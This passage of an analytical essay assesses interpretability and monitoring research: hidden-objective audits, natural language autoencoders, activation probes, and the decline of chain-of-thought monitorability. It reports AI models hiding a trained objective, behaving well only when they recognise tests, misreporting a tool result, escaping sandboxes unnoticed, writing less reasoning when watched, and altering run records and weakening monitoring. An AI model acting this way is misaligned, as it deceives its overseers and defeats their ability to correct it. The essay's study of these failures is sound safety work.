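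### The choice of texts

All these scores depend on the text researchers gave the model. Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits come from four sentence patterns, and a circuit that handles "The secretaries near the cars" may not explain how the model chooses a verb in a contract or a poem. The same problem appeared earlier with a neuron in BERT that seemed to be about songs, dates or business cards, depending on the collection of text.

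Rare behaviour is easiest to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. If a second role accounted for one in 1,000 of a neuron's activations, a researcher who looked at 200 of them chosen at random would have an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of seeing no examples of it. The resulting description would fit nearly everything in the sample but wrongly leave out the second role.

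testingthewaters suggests several kinds of text that might expose such gaps. One is a randomly generated puzzle in which some of the facts stay hidden and the model has to predict the next observation from recent ones. The model can't have memorised the pattern, so an explanation based on familiar text may fail. Others are the odd strings known as glitch tokens, which make models behave erratically, and the documents developers use to shape a model's character. testingthewaters also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. A label such as "Texas" on a prompt about Dallas might not pass.

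### Small models nobody has explained

Size isn't the only obstacle to explaining a model. In January 2026, researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of "uninterpreted" models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to the field. Llama 3.1 8B has more than five million times as many. All the weights of an AlgZoo model would fit on a few sheets of paper, so a lack of computing power or the limits of human memory can't explain why it remains uninterpreted.

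Some of these models may be unexplained only because few people have tried. AlgZoo is therefore weak evidence that small networks resist explanation, but it is a good test of the claim that the main problem is scale. If researchers can't fully explain a model with 1,500 parameters after a serious attempt, larger budgets for labelling the features of commercial models won't obviously make full explanations possible.

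### Why one percentage would mislead

Researchers can now explain some simple behaviours of real language models well enough to predict what happens when they change the model's internal activity. Two groups using different methods on different models found similar steps behind the Dallas answer, so the steps are unlikely to be an artifact of one method. Neurons also look more useful for interpretation than most researchers believed in 2024.

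Most of these successes, though, explain how a model chooses a single word, or at most a line of verse, while current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Most also concern neurons, or features that stand in for them, and explain much less about attention. Sharkey and colleagues note that individual attention heads also do several unrelated things, so researchers can't easily fill that gap by labelling heads one at a time.

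Researchers can understand most of a model's neurons and still be unable to fully explain many of its behaviours. Suppose they can read 90 per cent of the neurons, and a behaviour depends on 20 of them. If the unreadable neurons are spread at random, the chance that all 20 are readable is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. With 200 neurons, as in the grammar circuits, it is practically zero. One unreadable neuron may not spoil an explanation, but it is unclear how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain by reading 90 per cent of its neurons. Conversely, they may need to read very few neurons to explain a particular behaviour, since 0.04 per cent of Llama's neurons was enough to account for nearly all of its performance on the grammar test.

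Any overall percentage would also need a rule for weighting behaviours. Weighting them by how often the model uses them would give grammar a large share and rare deception almost none, though the deception matters far more to anyone overseeing the model. Weighting them equally would require a complete list of behaviours. Cammarata, whose 90 per cent is the most quoted figure in the debate, regards it as a broad indication of what a network is like and advises against relying on it too heavily.

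Narrower claims are more informative because other people can check them. Arora and colleagues claim that about 200 neurons produce nearly all of one model's preference for the right verb in four kinds of sentence, and a critic could refute that by testing a fifth kind. There is no comparable experiment for Hilton's 0.01 per cent, or for any other figure meant to cover a whole model.

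## Whether looking inside finds what outside testing misses

A probe that exposes a fault ordinary tests would have missed is useful to a developer even if most of the network remains unexplained. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives three reasons to expect this benefit from looking inside a model. A monitor that relies only on the model's outputs must be capable enough to follow the model, can't get at knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs, and may stop working once developers train against it.

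These are reasons to try white-box methods, but they don't show that the methods work. *Rogue AI agents*, drawing on Segerie's critique, argues that finding something interpretable in a model is different from showing a safety benefit over simpler behavioural approaches. To show such a benefit, researchers have to try both kinds of method on the same problem.

### The hidden-objective exercise

The best-known attempt is the 2025 exercise that Amodei cited, in which one group at Anthropic trained a fault into a model and other teams looked for it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused it in 2026, describe how it was made. The trainers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during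 training. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

Several teams found the objective without being told what it was. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which makes it hard to tell how much interpretability contributed.

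In a later experiment, Anthropic researchers gave AI agents the same task, with a sparse autoencoder as one of their tools. The agents could succeed if the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, but failed if its training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

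The exercise shows that investigators can detect and explain a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that they need interpretability to do so. It also can't show how well investigators can rule out a fault, because there was always one to find. A fairer test would include some models without a fault and count how often the teams reported one anyway.

### Readable features against a simple probe

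In 2025, Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders by comparing two white-box methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a model. The researchers had hoped that a probe limited to a few of an autoencoder's features would rely on harmfulness itself and ignore accidental properties of the training examples, such as their length or tone. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly did no better than a simple probe on unfamiliar requests.

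One likely reason is that an autoencoder learns its features without any information about how they will be used, while a probe learns from examples of what it has to find. The autoencoder also discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, which may include some of the evidence of harm.

This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to detect something, since the simpler probe generally did at least as well. But its weights don't explain what makes a request harmful, and researchers still need labelled examples to fit one. The result also doesn't show whether either probe beats a program that just reads the request.

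Researchers have also tried to improve on simple probes by using the model's own abilities. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) discusses "prompted probing", in which researchers tell the model what to look for and then apply a probe to the resulting activations. This partly blurs the distinction between probing a model and asking it, because the model does some of the judging.

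### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing misbehaviour

The Sonnet 4.5 case is a more direct comparison, because Anthropic ran the same tests on the same model with and without an internal intervention. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. After Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

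Nanda and colleagues cite this as a case in which outside testing stopped working and interpretability researchers fixed it. They also point out that sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

The 8 per cent may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because subtracting a direction changes everything the direction carries. A prompt that mentions a test may also make a model more careful, more formal or more suspicious, so a direction derived from that prompt may contain some of each. Removing it could make the model less careful as well as less aware of the test. A large enough push in almost any direction can also damage a model's judgement. Nanda's team says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from evaluation awareness and isn't a side effect.

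Researchers can test for general damage by adding random vectors of the same size. If the model then misbehaved 3 per cent of the time, perhaps only 5 of the 8 percentage points would come from the loss of evaluation awareness. If the random vectors had no effect, general damage would be an unlikely explanation, but the original vector might still have removed some caution along with the awareness.

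A better check would be to leave the model unsteered and make the tests so realistic that it no longer recognised them as tests. If about 8 per cent of its actions were still bad, the steering result would look sound. But Nanda's team thinks sufficiently realistic tests are very difficult to build, at least in the long run, which is the main reason to use steering. So researchers are most likely to need the method in cases where they can't easily check it.

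Even without that check, the experiment was valuable because it showed that the 0 per cent did not establish that the model was free of problems. It doesn't supply a reliable replacement figure, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness and a stronger one might have produced a different number. The researchers also had little explanation for the misbehaviour. According to Nanda and colleagues, they had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening in the model.

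### Turning activations into text and back

Probes and steering vectors only help with properties somebody has thought of in advance. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to show investigators what is in an activation without requiring a particular question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two extra copies of the model they are studying.

They first run the original model on some text and save an activation *h* from a middle or late layer. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe the activation, with *h* inserted where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation in ordinary language. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only that explanation and tries to produce the original list of numbers. Its attempt is *ĥ*, and training reduces the average of

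‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. An explanation therefore counts as good if another model can use it to rebuild the activation.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean activation, and 1 means they are perfect. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

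This procedure doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They now have Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training begins.

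The two copies could still develop a private code that looks like English but carries information in, say, sentence order. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in what the words mean.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6, like Haiku before it, planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model switched its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

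Another experiment is more convincing, because the edited explanation didn't contain the new answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

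### What natural language autoencoders found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages. In a conversation that mentioned vodka, for example, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

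This made them suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. This is one of the best results for explanation, because the researchers confirmed it with evidence from outside the model. They learned where to look from the NLA's explanations, but the problem itself was obvious to anyone reading the answers, and an engineer might have guessed the cause without an NLA.

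NLAs also helped explain a fault that behavioural tests had already found, in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. In one test, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the point where the model gave the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result.

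The strongest case for detection concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random points in the model's response, generated an explanation for each and had another model judge whether it referred to a test. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one explanation did. This happened in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

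In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of awareness in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. One false alarm among 50 explanations would be enough to mark a transcript as aware, so a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would mark about 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. Since the actual rate was below 1 per cent, the judge evidently makes fewer mistakes than that on ordinary chats.

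The figures could also mislead because the verbaliser is itself a language model. It may recognise the format of a famous benchmark from the activation, while the model under study might have represented that format without concluding that it was being tested. Some of the explanations counted as showing awareness did little more than name the benchmark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out by changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Measured awareness also rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but an awareness rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean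 the model assigned a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

On the blackmail evaluation, reading the model's output revealed its suspicion more often than the NLA did, probably because the suspicion took up a small part of a long response and the 50 random points missed it. Investigators therefore have good reason to use both methods.

They could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might prompt it to work out something it hadn't considered during the conversation, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are sensible, but a direct comparison would show how much they matter.

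### The hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model whose training included the invented Oxford paper. They asked an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find out why the model behaved oddly, and gave it different sets of tools. For a run to succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just list the odd behaviours.

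The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected chocolate to everything else.

This is better evidence for interpretability than the original exercise, because the researchers varied the tools while keeping the task the same, and the NLA had learned only from general text. It doesn't show that NLAs are always the best tool, because an NLA added nothing when the auditor could search the early training documents. In those cases the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. The NLA also mainly helped to explain the odd behaviours, and didn't help the auditor find many more of them.

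The auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. If repeated runs were independent, an auditor with a 13 per cent success rate would have about a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. But the investigator would then have ten reports, of which probably only one or two were right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could pick out the right ones because they knew the answer.

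The NLA also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented paper. Its output may have come partly from those weights and not only from the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden objective might not care where the output came from, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular moment.

The results also depended on the choice of layer. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the bias. An auditor who chose the later layer could have missed the objective, so a model may have an objective that an NLA doesn't mention.

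### How the explanations go wrong

The explanations often contain false statements. In the rabbit example, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the explanations' claims about the original text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about a passage's general theme were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about a person or thing 28 per cent, and claims about a specific detail 24 per cent.

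An investigator can catch these errors by reading the passage. There is no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which are usually the ones the investigator cares about. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring words, then try to confirm them by another method. Claims about the text are more likely to be true when they recur. The same may reasonably be expected of claims about the model's thoughts, but nobody has shown this.

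*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way and another that started from false descriptions, which they had told Claude to write instead of its best guesses. After training, the second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA made more plausible claims, but their share still fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during the main stage of training.

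A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. One possible reason is that most of the useful information is in the last part of each explanation, which usually quotes the latest word in the model's input. When the experimenters trained an NLA using only that part, it scored 0.67.

The method was more robust in other ways. The experimenters also had Claude weave a love of ancient Carthage into its descriptions, and training removed nearly all of it, presumably because it didn't help with reconstruction. They used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. The test is a strong reason not to judge an NLA by its reconstruction score, but a weaker reason to dismiss findings that Anthropic confirmed by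 other means.

A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which an NLA might miss but other internal methods might detect.

The Jacobian lens, another method from 2026, is less likely to produce made-up descriptions, because it describes an activation by calculating its average effect on the model's outputs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, the lens reads a part of the model's activity where evaluation awareness and hidden objectives show up before they reach any output. If the lens and an NLA pointed to the same thought, an investigator would have more reason to believe the model had it.

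### Monitors on live traffic

NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model does. An NLA generates around 500 word fragments for every activation it explains, so covering a transcript of 10,000 fragments would require generating 5 million. Companies watch large volumes of traffic with probes, which take much less compute. Training an NLA for a mid-sized model needn't cost much. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B took 16 chips a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at $2.50 an hour.

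Google's probes are the best documented. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because they look so much like requests for help with defence. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

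Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 word fragments, of which 10 are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1. A probe that averages the scores gets about −0.99 and doesn't flag the prompt. One that takes the highest score gets 5, but a single stray fragment could also trigger it. Kramár and colleagues had good results from a probe that averages the scores over stretches of 10 fragments and takes the highest average.

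They also combined the two kinds of method, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model that reads the request. When the probe passed on 8 per cent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. This is the clearest result in favour of combining white-box and black-box methods. It also shows that the probe's main advantage was its low cost. Alone, it found about as much as a good language model reading the text would, but it was cheap enough to run on every request. Running a language model as capable as the monitored one on every request could double the cost of serving the monitored model.

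The findings informed the probes that Google now uses on live versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic has a similar system, in which probes screen traffic and a language model examines suspicious cases more closely. *AI Safety at the Frontier* compares the two. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model, rather than one as Google's do, and check the answer as well as the request. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did well when testers tried to get past them. In Google's harder cyber tests, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method.

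Both systems look for people misusing a model. Neither tests whether a probe can catch a model that is trying to deceive its developers, so their success in production is little evidence about that problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls it an open question how well such probes would work against a model that tries to evade them. Its probes also learned from another language model's labels. A probe trained this way may react faster and cost less to run than the model that labelled its examples, but it will tend to miss the same cases.

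OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring internal traffic in which activation probes form the first layer. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and human staff. The probes inspect every word fragment the model produces, according to *Rogue AI agents*.

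The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been a good test of such a system, but the evidence from it favours a black-box method. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody can make the same estimate for activation probes from the published reports. As Henry notes, the outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

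Monitors may perform better in a company's own tests than in actual use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Nanda's case for another layer of defence

This evidence fits well with Neel Nanda's 2025 argument that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI but can catch some of what other safeguards miss. According to Wiblin, Nanda once thought the field had a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", and later came to think it had a high chance of being a medium one. Nanda compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which let a fault through only where their holes line up.

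The argument depends on internal and external tests missing different problems, and the studies above vary in how well they support this. A probe that learns its labels from a text classifier will probably miss some of what the classifier misses. The evaluation-awareness results are more promising, because the NLA found signs of awareness in seven evaluations where the model's writing contained none, while reading the output worked better in the blackmail test. But Opus 4.6 may have had no reason to hide its awareness, and a model that was hiding a plan might leave fewer traces in both its internals and its output. When Anthropic tested NLAs on the Haiku model it had trained to conceal its objective, the auditor usually failed without the training data.

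Nanda also values explanations that make an alarming result less alarming. He wants Google DeepMind's safety team to tell decision-makers when a demonstration isn't really frightening, so that they will believe the team when one is. The tool-call case is an example of how interpretability could help, since the behaviour looked like a lie but the internal evidence pointed to something more ordinary. When he investigated the model that resisted shutdown, he reached a similar conclusion without any internal tools.

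The layered approach can lower the chance of missing a deceptive model, but Nanda accepts that it can't prove a model is honest, even when none of the monitors flags a problem. A developer who follows his advice still has to decide how capable a system to release, based on checks that might all have missed the same thing.

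## Whether understanding can keep pace with capability

A monitor that catches most problems in this year's models may miss most of them in next year's, so developers need to know whether their tools are improving faster than the models. In 2025, Amodei described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He gave dates for his forecasts, so readers can compare them with events.

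### The forecasts so far

In April 2025, Amodei bet that, on the trajectory at the time, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. That means between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to settle the bet. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is less than a month away if the deadline is the start of that year and about 13 months away if it is the end.

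Anthropic hasn't reached that goal. It runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the audits of the model with a planted objective, an AI auditor that had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but not the training data succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when Anthropic has succeeded, because Amodei's essay doesn't list the problems or set a pass mark.

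In 2025 the research Amodei was betting on consisted mainly of finding features and tracing circuits, and Anthropic's team has since moved much of its effort elsewhere. If a reliable diagnostic tool does arrive by 2035, it may come from a method that hardly existed when he made the bet, in which case he would have been right about the date but wrong about the method.

AI researchers in general were less hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Only 20 per cent of respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. That is harder than Amodei's goal, since a tool can flag a fault without explaining every choice, and the respondents answered before anyone had extracted millions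 of features from a commercial model. With just over a year to go until 2028, the majority's doubt still looks right.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose understanding has to improve by a factor of 2^k to be adequate for today's models. It doubles m times a year, while capability, and with it the amount there is to understand, doubles n times a year. After t years the remaining gap is

2^(k − (m − n)t)

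and it closes when the exponent reaches zero, which takes

t = k / (m − n) years.

With k = 10, understanding has to improve about a thousandfold.

| Doublings of understanding a year (m) | Capability doubles once a year (n = 1) | Capability doubles twice a year (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 2 | 10 years | Never |
| 4 | 3.3 years | 5 years |

How long understanding takes to catch up with capability depends much more on the difference between their growth rates than on the size of the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the field would have to advance between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, which is about 5.6 to 12.3 doublings. If understanding doubles twice a year and capability doubles once, catching up takes about 6 years for the smaller gap and 12 for the larger, so a hundredfold disagreement about the gap changes the answer by less than seven years. But if understanding doubles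 only 1.1 times a year, closing a thousandfold gap takes 100 years instead of 10.

In this model, with k = 10 and n = 1, understanding would have to double two or three times a year to close the gap within Amodei's range of five to ten years. Closing it in two years would require six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, each year.

Nobody knows m, and it may not exist. Researchers can double a count of features by training a larger dictionary. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent of neurons works out at 1.9 doublings a year, but the two figures aren't comparable, and 90 per cent can't double again. On the strictest tests Gao describes, every technique scores zero, which doubling would leave unchanged.

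The other rate is no easier to measure, because a model that is twice as capable isn't necessarily twice as hard to understand. The number of neurons a researcher would have to account for grew much faster with model size in the Gemma 3 family than in the Granite family. Progress may also come in jumps. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it can't be used to predict a date.

### The growing need for white-box methods

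Much of the oversight of AI agents depends on reading what they write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. This worked fairly well on earlier models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. It also found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

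Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. AISI tested how hard a maths problem each model could solve without doing so. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student at most about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. This increase of 2.7 doublings is one of the few figures in this debate that directly measures part of the gap between capability and understanding.

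AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, known only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs there. AISI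 was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The developers' own results agree with AISI's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra having more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and needing fewer written steps to solve a problem.

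There are reasons not to read too much into this. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in text that looked unrelated, and the model seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

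Still, models may sometimes write less of their reasoning without being instructed to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. Models now often suspect that they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated.

A more lasting problem is that the decline seems to result from the same things that make models better. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning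 and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over what it wrote there. They call these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. If they are right, each gain in capability increases how much a model computes and reduces the share of that computation a monitor can read.

The trend has continued since Astra's release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitoring both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. AISI also thinks monitoring remains useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes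 long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Developers could do something to slow any loss of their ability to monitor models' reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. In 2025 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitoring. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this ability. Safety work could contribute to that as well. Process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may require developers to train the chain of thought directly. The brief allows that this might be the right choice even if it makes monitoring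 worse.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

More capable models could also speed up interpretability. In 2023 researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2. AI agents now describe neurons in much larger models, test their own descriptions and audit other models for hidden objectives. Transluce's *Research* page lists an August 2026 project on activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) for trillion-parameter models. Transluce says it aims to train models that are "superhuman" at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour.

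Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes a related tool, the predictive concept decoder, whose answers are easier to trace. One part of the decoder reduces an activation to 16 concepts, and another predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone, so an investigator can see which concepts each prediction came from.

Whether such tools can keep up depends partly on whether a weaker model can explain a stronger one. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, the blogger tsogt argues that it can, citing the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Developers could then use an older, better-tested model to interpret each new one. But Barez cites research in which models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other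 models did. If that holds generally, the best available explainer is a copy of the model being studied, and a deceptive model would have a reason to explain itself badly. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

AI research agents also seem to do best when a task has a clear score. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mathematics is even easier to verify, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. No program can similarly check an explanation of why a model lied. These agents may therefore speed up capability research more than interpretability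 research.

Researchers can check an agent's explanation as they would a person's, by prediction and by intervention. Barez thinks accurate prediction isn't enough, because an explanation can sound right without helping anyone notice a mistake. In a research agenda, Barez proposes a system that would start from an expert's objection to a model's answer. An agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the parts responsible, compare several ways of changing them and predict the side effects. It would then change the model permanently and report whether the change worked. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helped the expert catch errors.

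One of Barez's own examples shows how difficult that standard is to meet. A patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and a medical AI suggests a lung infection. The imagined system explains that the AI gave too little weight to the flight and therefore to jet lag, which Barez presents as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't normally cause those symptoms, and a doctor would want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal and is more likely after a long flight. A doctor who accepted the explanation and had the model permanently corrected towards jet lag would have made the model more dangerous.

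The volume of output is another problem. Suppose agents produce 10,000 explanations, of which 500 are false, and people have time to check 100. The checkers would find about five false ones on average, from which they could estimate that the error rate was probably between 2 and 11 per cent. About 495 false explanations would remain, and nobody would know which they were.

Suppose, in the growth model, that people's own work doubles understanding once every two years, and that each doubling of capability adds c more doublings of understanding through better AI researchers. Then m = 0.5 + cn, where m and n are the yearly doublings of understanding and capability. Faster AI progress closes the gap sooner if c is 1.2 but later if c is 0.8, and at 0.8 the gap never closes once capability doubles more than 2.5 times a year. Nobody has measured c, but explanations are hard to check, which is a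 good reason to suspect that c is below 1 for now.

### Slowing AI development to gain time

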